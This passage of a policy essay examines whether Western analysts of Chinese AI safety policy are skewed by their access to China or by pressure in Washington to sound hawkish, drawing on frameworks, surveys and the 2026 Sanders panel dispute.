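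Lee accepts that Chinese companies do real safety work and that some Chinese researchers take loss of control seriously. But these researchers seem to have much less authority than the security and industrial ministries. Lee also says it is fair to ask which humans Xi Jinping means when he calls for "human control" of AI.

Some of the harshest writing on Chinese AI addresses a different question from Sheehan's. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, describes advanced Chinese systems as a "serious and growing threat" to American security. It counts seven or more companies in China whose highly capable models anyone can download. A reader could accept both points and still agree with Sheehan, because Chinese officials can worry about a technology while Chinese companies spread it around the world.

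### Where they disagree

Most of these writers agree about the facts. Sheehan, Colville and Lee all explain that *anquan* is ambiguous. A year before Colville's critique, Sheehan pointed out that the "safety" evaluations in China's first AI regulations were meant partly to stop politically sensitive content. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025), published days before the critique, explained Chinese AI policy since 2017 as a struggle between control and growth. Lee gave much the same account a year later.

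Analysts with access differ from those without it more in emphasis than in conclusions. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* summarised China's first national standards on AI security, apparently the ones Colville analysed, and reported that they dealt with "current harms" rather than emerging frontier risks. Colville wrote that the standards put the political security of the regime first. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who read only Concordia's summary might think of harms such as fraud or dangerous medical advice, and not of political topics such as Taiwan.

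The phrase "current harms" resembles the professional euphemisms that Perry Link described among China scholars, and it comes from Concordia, whose staff live in Beijing. But a one-line summary has little room for detail, so the phrase is only a hint of softened wording. Concordia's conclusion was also no more favourable than Colville's. Both told readers that the standards did not address the risks that worry frontier AI researchers.

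Link's argument also implies that analysts who depend on access will stay silent about the political red lines. Two articles by Sheehan (2024 and July 2026) and two by Singer (January 2025 and May 2026) do not mention Xinjiang, Tibet or Taiwan, while Colville's critique discusses both the Uyghurs and Taiwan. But Sheehan and Singer were writing about dangerous AI abilities and how governments might test for them, and an author with no concern about getting a visa could easily leave Xinjiang out of such an article.

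Sheehan and Singer criticise Chinese censorship, though more briefly than Colville would have. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) refers in its second paragraph to the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) advises Washington not to copy China's approach to regulation, since many parts of it conflict with American values on free speech and on the state's power over companies.

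Their writing on computer chips is more revealing. When Graylin visited Shanghai in July 2026, the request he heard most was for the United States to take Chinese firms off its sanctions and export-control lists. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, had already rejected any deal that relaxed chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. Sheehan agreed, and wrote that if Chinese officials wanted only such a bargain, "we should walk away". Analysts who were adjusting their conclusions to please Beijing would be unlikely to oppose it on the issue its officials raise most often. But opposing Beijing on chips is popular in Washington, so they risk little at home by doing it.

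#### How much influence Chinese scientists have

Analysts disagree on an important factual question, which is how much influence academics have on Chinese policy. Sheehan's case in 2024 depended on scientists such as Yao and Gao, because he thought senior academics had a stronger voice in Chinese policy than their American counterparts. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, says that academics debate AI governance intensely but that much of the debate seems to have little influence on policy. After his 2026 visit, Colville asked in China Chatbot how far Yao and Gao represented the businesses building the technology.

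Contacts could mislead an AI analyst even when fear plays no part. The Chinese experts who attend international meetings on AI safety are mostly the ones who care about it. They may sincerely overestimate their influence, and they have some reason to exaggerate it to foreigners. An analyst who knows twenty such experts could become convinced that their views are spreading through the government, while the officials who ignore them never meet foreign researchers. This would resemble host-selected information, except that the experts partly select themselves.

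Some evidence supports Sheehan. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that summer that self-improving AI could escape human control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's Shanghai conference. The leadership had therefore chosen to hear from someone with this concern. Nobody outside the room knows whether he raised it with them, or what they thought of it.

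### Whether visits or bans changed anyone's mind

Colville is the best available example of an analyst who gained access, because he wrote about the same subject before and after touring the laboratories in spring 2026. His opinion of the companies improved. In 2025 he treated their safety pledge as part of a Party-led system that put politics first. After the tour he wrote that companies "really ARE leading the way on AI safety", because engineers were trying to restrain their agents before regulators had issued any guidance.

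He also became less inclined to see a single official line behind every model, suspecting that differences in how models handle political questions came more from each company's culture and target markets than from the CAC. But he did not adopt Sheehan's more hopeful view of extreme risks. The second half of the same heading was "AGI really ISN'T their concern". He also thought the Party might later tighten its hold on the industry, as it had with the blogging platform Weibo.

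Access may have made Colville kinder, or he may have learned something true about engineers that he could not have found in a standards document. He moved to ASPI just after the trip, and had lived in Beijing before he wrote his critique, so he cannot neatly be classed as lacking access at either date. Afra Wang went on the same tour and came away less reassured about long-term risks. In *Mandate of AI* she describes researchers devoted to the technology "with almost monastic intensity" who did not seem to think it was their job to consider the fate of humanity.

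It would be useful to compare what analysts wrote before and after losing access, but China sanctioned MERICS too early for this. The sanctions came in March 2021, when, by Sheehan's account, concern about extreme AI risks was only beginning to surface among Chinese scientists, so MERICS researchers had probably written little about the subject by then. Sheehan and Singer do not report having lost access, and their policy advice has stayed fairly constant. In 2024 Sheehan thought that binding agreements with China were unlikely but that narrow technical exchanges might be possible, and he thought much the same in 2026.

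### How the judgments look against later events

If access made analysts too kind, their judgments should have turned out too favourable more often than too harsh. Enough has happened since 2024 to check some of those judgments, but analysts also disagree about how sincere Chinese officials are, which is still hard to observe.

In September 2024, weeks after Sheehan's article appeared, a Chinese standards committee published an AI safety framework under the CAC's guidance, which supported his claim about official attention. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) calls the framework China's first official account of a future loss of control, in which AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. A second version in September 2025 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle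 of governance.

The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), went further, stating that AI was already showing signs of improving itself and that people should be alert to whether its speed and direction would outrun human foresight and control. On the next page it called promoting AI innovation the "first priority". Sheehan and Lee could each cite it to support their own view.

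Senior leaders used similar language. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang warned that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments were slow to regulate AI, according to the OECD's machine-written summary, *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). In July Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". A ministry's expert committee had used almost the same words in 2021, as had Xi's own governance initiative in 2023, so an analyst who treated the speech as a change of heart would be giving him too much credit.

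Statements like these are weak tests anyway, because officials can make them easily. In 2024, Sheehan named two more demanding signs to watch for. One was a Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. China launched one in February 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called it a critical data point while noting that little was publicly known about it. Its Chinese name describes it as a research network for AI "development and safety", in that order, which makes it a much weaker sign than an institute whose main job is to test dangerous models.

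The other sign was a rule that would make developers test their models for extreme risks. The CAC and other agencies came closest to such a rule in May 2026, when they issued guidelines on AI agents. Developers must get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour, and the guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the dangers. Chinese standards also allow companies to commission outside safety assessments. But Triolo, writing after the Shanghai conference in July, found little public evidence that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory could demand to see models before release.

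New institutions have not separated frontier safety from political security, either. The standards committee now has a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai laboratory. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that he called for anticipating frontier risks at the group's first meeting. One of his deputies comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The committee has also published a 90-page study of AI agents. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* described the study as mainly about near-term problems such as data leaks, with some signs of concern about human control.

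The evidence supports Singer's "surprising consensus" less well. Lee cites a report that DeepSeek, one of the companies that signed the pledge, tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results. If so, DeepSeek has done the testing it promised but has not been as open as it promised. The Moonshot technicians who called safety research "overrated" also do not seem to share the consensus, although they were junior to the executives who make such pledges. Singer himself later supplied evidence against an optimistic view of the period. At the first official talks on AI between the two governments, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted an end to export controls.

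Colville was right that political control would remain central. The standards he criticised were due to take effect in November 2025, and Chen Yixin put political security first in an essay the next year. But Colville's doubts about convergence now look somewhat too strong, at least for official documents. The second framework, which expanded the section on loss of control, came out less than two months after he wrote.

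| Judgment | Later evidence | How it looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sheehan, August 2024: Beijing increasingly shares concerns about extreme risks | Three frameworks cover loss of control; no clear duty to test for it | Right about official attention, unproven on action |
| Singer, January 2025: developers in both countries agree on safeguards | DeepSeek reportedly tests without publishing; some engineers dismiss safety research | Somewhat too favourable |
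| Concordia AI, 2025: new national standards neglect frontier risks | Separate guidelines on AI agents followed in May 2026 | Right |
| Colville, July 2025: convergence is largely imagined, and politics comes first | Politics still comes first, but regulators wrote more about loss of control | Right about priorities, somewhat too harsh on convergence |

One judgment that was too favourable and one that was too harsh do not suggest a shared bias. The table contains only four judgments, and someone else might mark them differently. For example, a reader who thinks China's official frameworks are mostly for show would also call Sheehan too favourable. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* may have described the uncertainty best, saying that Chinese leaders have raised the subject but "haven't made up their mind".

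The same leaders dislike proposals to slow AI down. When several American AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", according to Lee. Sheehan had not expected Beijing to put safety ahead of progress, so this does not count against him. He wrote in 2024 that catching up with the United States would remain a top priority for the Party.

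### Other reasons for a favourable view

Jack Clark made the most favourable of the statements that Colville criticised, writing that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Clark helps run an American company whose coding tool is blocked in China, so fear of losing access there is a poor explanation for his statement. A motive related to American politics is easier to suggest. Opponents of AI regulation in the United States often argue that rules would only help China, which they believe does not care about safety, so someone who wants stricter American rules has a reason to find that China does care.

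Nathan Labenz travelled to China in 2026. The notes to his podcast episode on The Cognitive Revolution openly present it as an attempt to dismantle what he calls the "but China" argument. His evidence may be sound, but he had a conclusion to defend whether or not China would let him in again.

Analysts also tend to find what they specialise in. Singer and Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng are both listed as contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the dangers of advanced AI. People who work on that subject will notice when a Chinese committee writes about machines that copy themselves. Colville made his name by investigating Chinese propaganda in AI models, so he noticed the questions about Taiwan. If Colville had their access to China and they had his, all three would probably still write much the same articles as they do now.

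Funding may influence either side. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign propaganda, paid for Colville, Yang and colleagues' *Guided Intelligence*, a report on how China's AI strategy affects the world's information. The authors take responsibility for its conclusions. The agency could choose researchers who already studied the problem it cared about, so it did not need to influence them. A foundation that wants the two governments to talk could likewise choose analysts who believe in dialogue.

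Belief in dialogue may be the most important rival explanation, since it can produce both the access and the favourable conclusion. People who think talking to China about AI is useful are more likely to seek and receive invitations. The three Americans behind Kelly and colleagues' hopeful account of their April 2026 trip had gone to present the American case on loss of control. Someone who thought such talks pointless would probably have stayed at home, so travellers would sound more hopeful than other analysts even if visiting China changed nobody's mind.

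Sheehan does not think dialogue depends on believing what Chinese officials say. He expects American negotiators to question their counterparts in detail to learn whether they have thought hard about a risk, and then to weigh the answers against China's interests. He also argues that foreigners often badly misunderstand Chinese regulation "from afar". Sheehan does not mention Colville, but this argument is the best defence of access, because contact can correct an outsider's errors in either direction. Colville seems to have come to a similar view, since he ended his account of the 2026 visit by writing that "Nothing beats the nuances of being on the ground".

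Analysts who share contacts tend to make the same mistakes. In May 2026 Singer argued that concern about extreme risks was no longer one-sided, citing tests by the Shanghai laboratory and Clark's remark that its results were similar to Anthropic's. Sheehan and Singer often write together, and they and Concordia follow many of the same Chinese scientists. Three favourable articles from this circle are therefore weaker evidence than three by people who have never read each other's work.

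### What a proper comparison would require

Colville and the analysts he criticised all argued from selected articles and documents, and none of them counted anything. A researcher could do better by collecting everything a list of analysts has published about Chinese AI safety since 2023, and recording which of them have visited China, had Chinese co-authors or been refused a visa. Readers who did not know the authors' names would then pick out the claims that later events had settled and mark each as right, too favourable or too harsh.

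The small number of settled claims would make bias hard to detect. Unbiased analysts should err in each direction about equally often. By luck alone, three errors would all be favourable one time in eight, and five errors about 3% of the time. If access pushed the share of favourable errors from 50% to 65%, a study would need about 85 independent errors to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the change. The whole field may not yet have made that many checkable errors.

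Analysts' views would be easier to compare if they made more claims that could turn out to be wrong. The claim that "China is taking safety more seriously" is consistent with almost anything that might happen. Sheehan, Colville and Lee could instead each give a probability that Beijing will, before the end of 2027, require companies to test new models for loss of control.

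## Pressures on Western analysts to be harsher on China

An analyst who worries about getting into China may also worry about seeming soft on China at home. The first fear could make published work too lenient and the second too harsh, so proving that one of them exists does not establish which way the field leans. Nearly all the evidence about the second fear comes from the United States.

American organisations that study China have complained about both governments. In December 2020 the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which favours exchange, sent a questionnaire to 125 universities, think tanks and other non-profits, and 82 replied. *American International Relations and Security Programs Focused on China* (Berris, Costigan et al., 2021) reports that 17 had difficulty getting visas or permission to go to China, and 13 mentioned fears for their safety there. But 23 complained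 about US government visa and travel restrictions, and 26 said that polarised American policy and rhetoric had harmed their work. The answers date from the last weeks of Donald Trump's first term, when relations were unusually bad.

### What an analyst can lose at home

Many China specialists hope to work in government, often in jobs that require a security clearance. Applicants must list recent foreign travel and close foreign contacts, so someone who has spent years getting to know people in Beijing has more to explain than someone who has never been there.

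Universities can also lose funding over ties to China. In 2018 Congress barred the Defense Department from paying for Chinese-language teaching at universities that hosted a Confucius Institute, a language centre backed by the Chinese government, and most of the institutes have since closed. In 2024 a House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party investigated American universities' joint institutes in China, and Georgia Tech withdrew from its institute in Shenzhen.

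Some organisations benefit from American alarm about China. One respondent to Berris and colleagues called it "a boon to our work", while another worried that government money was going to research that tends to produce "negative exposé reports". Ten of the 82 organisations got more than half their funding from the US government, and they worked mainly on military, security and human rights issues. The government may have chosen them because they already studied those subjects, so the funding may not have changed what they wrote.

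The most serious domestic risk was prosecution. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to combat economic espionage, but prosecutors also charged academics with hiding Chinese ties from the agencies that funded them. Agents arrested Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped the case a year later. The department ended the programme in February 2022. The official in charge said that he had seen no sign of bias in its decisions, but that the programme had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

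In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities from December 2021 to March 2022, as the programme was ending. Of the 1,304 who replied, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, 61% had thought about leaving the country, and about 45% wanted to avoid applying for federal grants. They also used the addresses on published papers to track careers, and found that a growing number of Chinese-origin scientists were moving from the United States to China.

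An advocacy group helped distribute the survey, and frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer. The survey is still good evidence that many of them feared their own government, but it is much weaker evidence of pressure to be harsher on China, because a chemist under investigation for leaving a Chinese grant off a form gains nothing by criticising Beijing.

### How think-tank staff describe the pressure

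Policy analysts are more likely to benefit from sounding tough on China. For their draft paper *Under Pressure* (2024), Cerny and Truex surveyed staff and associates of 102 American think tanks and similar organisations between August and October 2023. Of the 7,841 people on their list, 495 (6.3%) completed the survey. They also interviewed 55 people. Cerny and Truex disclose that they are both Democrats who have publicly taken less confrontational positions on China.

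Asked whether they or their colleagues had ever felt social pressure to express certain views on China policy, 108 respondents (about 22%) said yes. About 75 of them gave details, and 60 of those described pressure to be more hawkish. The paper's abstract puts the share who noted hawkish pressure at roughly a quarter, which is too high. If all 108 had split the same way as those who gave details, the share would be about 17%, and some of them were reporting pressure on colleagues.

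Respondents with milder views were more likely to report pressure to be harsher on China, with 34% reporting it in the least confrontational quarter of the sample and 16% in the most confrontational quarter. Women, Asian respondents and Black respondents were also more likely to report it. Several Chinese American interviewees said that people questioned their loyalty, and one interviewee had received death threats over their position on China policy.

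Direct censorship was unusual, though one interviewee's boss had suppressed an article for being too critical of current policy. More often, the pressure came from seeing who got ahead. Older colleagues warned younger ones not to look like a "panda-hugger", and those who wanted government jobs chose their words most carefully. Many learned to list the threats from China before making a moderate argument, a habit that Cerny and Truex call "discourse mirroring". It resembles the euphemisms that Perry Link described among China scholars, but with the opposite slant. One interviewee guessed that colleagues whose views were a five on a ten-point scale of hawkishness talked as if they were a seven. Hawkish interviewees felt no need to adopt the other side's language.

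Half of the survey's respondents, chosen at random, had to type in their names before answering, while the other half were anonymous. This made little difference across the whole sample. But among people who reported pressure, those who had given their names were more hawkish by about a quarter to half a point on five-point questions, such as whether American forces should defend Taiwan.

That second result is fragile. It is based on about a hundred people, and the question about pressure came at the end, so having to give a name could already have influenced their answers. Some respondents with favourable views of China also quit when asked for their names. Cerny and Truex think this hid part of the effect, but losing those people would make the named group look more hawkish even if nobody changed an answer.

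### The Sanders panel

In 2026 a dispute over AI showed how quickly contact with Chinese experts can draw accusations. On 29 April, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont chaired a public discussion at the Capitol about whether AI threatens human survival. The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher David Krueger took part, and Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined by video from China. Xue, a professor at Tsinghua University, chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance and is a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

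All four agreed that prominent warnings about extinction were not overstated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Zeng said that existing systems already posed catastrophic risks. Xue called the idea of an AI race between the two countries an "inaccurate narrative" and said they shared an interest in safety research.

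Attacks on Sanders's meeting of US and Chinese scientists on AI began before it took place. In a post quoted by the news site Domino Theory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", and compared this to taking economic advice from Hugo Chávez, the late Venezuelan president. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but that Americans should not partner with the Chinese Communist Party to discuss them. In Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, leading scientists from the two countries could do the same.

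On 18 May, Sam Lyman, head of research at the Bitcoin Policy Institute in Washington, made the more serious charge that the panel was "the culmination of an influence campaign" to slow American AI, in the institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). A month before the panel, Sanders had introduced a bill to halt the construction of new AI data centres. Lyman called the panel "such an obvious psyop" and said it had prompted his research, according to WIRED's *China Didn’t Make Americans Hate Data Centers* (2026).

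Lyman and his employer both had an interest in the dispute. He had been Bessent's senior adviser and chief speechwriter and, before that, public policy director of Riot Platforms, a digital assets and AI infrastructure company. The institute promotes bitcoin and has spent two years arguing for American leadership in computing infrastructure, which a halt to data centres would set back. To his credit, Lyman states all of this in the report except the connection between Bessent and the panel.

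#### What the report documents and what it infers

| Subject | What Lyman documents | What he infers |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state media | Stories blaming American data centres for higher electricity bills | Beijing is running a campaign to slow American AI |
| Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai | He funds left-wing American groups, some of which oppose chip export controls or data centres | The groups are part of a Chinese influence campaign |
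| European billionaires | Their foundations gave large sums to American campaign groups, some of which later demanded a halt to data centres | The money helped to produce Sanders's bill |
| Xue and Zeng | They have official roles and often appear in Chinese state media | Their invitation was the result of an influence campaign |

Lyman offers no evidence that anyone in China arranged the invitation. He concedes that investigators would have to establish whether the media, the groups and the donors formally coordinate. He also writes that Xue criticised American chip controls on Chinese television less than three months before the panel, but the date he gives, February 2025, makes the gap fourteen months.

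The blogger Andy Masley answered the report in detail in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*. The Party owns or supervises all major Chinese media, so prominent Chinese academics will inevitably appear in them. Xue and Zeng are also well known abroad. Xue wrote a 2024 paper on extreme AI risks with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the field's most eminent scientists, and Zeng served on a United Nations advisory body on AI. The panel was not about data centres. Xue opposes export controls on advanced chips, yet Sanders's bill would also ban their export to countries without equivalent AI safeguards, including China. Masley's defence of the campaigners against this charge is more persuasive because he does not share their objections to data centres.

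China made some effort to influence the debate. In June OpenAI banned a group of accounts, probably Chinese, that had used ChatGPT to write posts against data centres, but it found that the posts had attracted little attention. OpenAI needs data centres and could have gained by blaming China for the opposition, so its finding deserves some weight. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) quotes Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, as saying "We haven't found much." Graphika, a company that analyses social media, told WIRED that Americans were leading the debate online.

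Other specialists also doubted the theory. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology, thought Chinese state media were probably exploiting existing arguments. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute warned that telling Americans that China had paid for their opinions was bad politics.

AI industry groups still made similar claims, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026). According to the Bitcoin Policy Institute (2026), House Republicans cited Lyman's report in a letter to the White House and the FBI, and he testified to a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee in September.

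Lyman mostly accused campaigners and donors rather than China analysts. But many of the Chinese experts whom AI analysts most need to meet hold official posts or appear in state media. A think tank that invites one of them to Washington now has reason to expect the same charge. No published account identifies an analyst who cancelled a meeting or changed a conclusion because of the dispute.

### Whether Washington rewards toughness

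The argument that analysts face pressure to be harsher on China rests mainly on career incentives. Cerny and Truex's interviewees thought confrontational views were the safest choice for anyone who wanted to advance. The two people they mentioned most often were the prominent hawks Mike Gallagher, who had chaired the House committee on China, and Matthew Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser. Analysts also find it hard to argue that a threat is small. One interviewee recalled warnings that Chinese-built metro carriages could spy on American passengers, which an expert could call unlikely but could not prove impossible.

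But Washington is less uniform in its views on China than its critics suggest. In the anonymous half of the survey, after adjusting for party, 28% of respondents agreed that engagement with China had failed and 3% wanted the president to declare a new Cold War, while 78% supported cooperation on shared concerns. These answers show that moderates have found jobs in Washington, often at institutions that share their views, though they do not prove that people speak as moderately in public. A few respondents felt pressure to be softer on China. Two worried that criticism of China would look racist, and another described an unwritten expectation among development specialists to support cooperation on health and climate.

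Moderates can also have distinguished careers. Several interviewees named Ryan Hass, a former White House official, as an influential critic of the prevailing mood. He takes part in an AI dialogue that the Brookings Institution has held with Tsinghua for seven years. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he and a colleague discuss Trump and Xi's agreement to resume official talks on AI. The political scientist Daniel Drezner observes that Trump has been reluctant to criticise China since starting the war with Iran, and that the hawks who joined the administration have been disappointed.

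The reward for toughness therefore seems to depend on the audience. It is probably strongest in Congress and for junior staff who want government jobs, and weaker with a president who wants a deal with Xi. It may also have declined since the survey, because some interviewees thought groupthink had peaked in 2022 or early 2023. In the Sanders dispute, toughness on China also helped people who opposed restrictions on American AI companies, whatever they thought of Beijing.

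### Discounting harsh reports

A reader should discount a harsh report from an analyst who benefits from being harsh just as much as a kind report from one who needs a visa. In the earlier example, half of China's AI safety efforts were serious, and candid analysts judged them correctly 80% of the time. Suppose analysts now present half of their favourable findings as unfavourable to look tough. Of every 100 reports, 75 are unfavourable, and 30 of those concern serious efforts. An unfavourable report should then lower a reader's belief that an effort is serious from 50% to 40%, rather than to 20% as it would if analysts were candid. A favourable report still raises it to 80%.

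The two pressures do not cancel out. Suppose candid reports would split evenly between favourable and unfavourable, but analysts reverse half of their unfavourable findings for fear of Beijing and half of their favourable ones for fear of Washington. Published reports will still split evenly, but half of each kind will concern serious efforts. A reader who cannot tell which analysts were under which pressure therefore cannot learn from either kind of report whether an effort is serious.

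This discount applies to an author's judgment, not to facts that anyone can check. Readers can look up the grants and newspaper articles that Lyman cites, whatever his motives, but should be more sceptical of his claim that they amount to a campaign. A motive for harshness also does not make a harsh conclusion false. Some of the hawks whom Cerny and Truex interviewed thought the US government still underestimated China, and they may be right.

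### Who feels each pressure more

No published study appears to have measured both pressures in the same people. Berris and colleagues came closest, but they surveyed organisations and did not measure self-censorship. The 2018 survey, in which scholars ranked Chinese political pressure below career and funding pressure, reached few people at think tanks. Only 27% of Cerny and Truex's respondents had expertise in East Asia. Comparing the two surveys therefore cannot show which pressure is stronger for a typical China analyst.

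Fear of seeming soft on China probably matters most to junior think-tank staff who want to work in government, especially if their views are already moderate. Academics who need fieldwork, people with relatives in China, and organisers of meetings with Chinese scientists are probably the most affected by fear of Beijing. A Chinese American researcher who hopes to join the State Department and has parents in Shanghai could feel both fears. Criticising Beijing might endanger the parents, and visiting them might complicate a security clearance, so the researcher may well decide to study something else.

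Retired scholars probably feel both pressures least. They no longer need archives or a government job, and interviewees close to retirement told Cerny and Truex that they felt little pressure in Washington. The retirement test for fear of Beijing could therefore also show which pressure had been stronger. If scholars' judgments generally became milder after they retired, that would suggest they had feared Washington more than Beijing.
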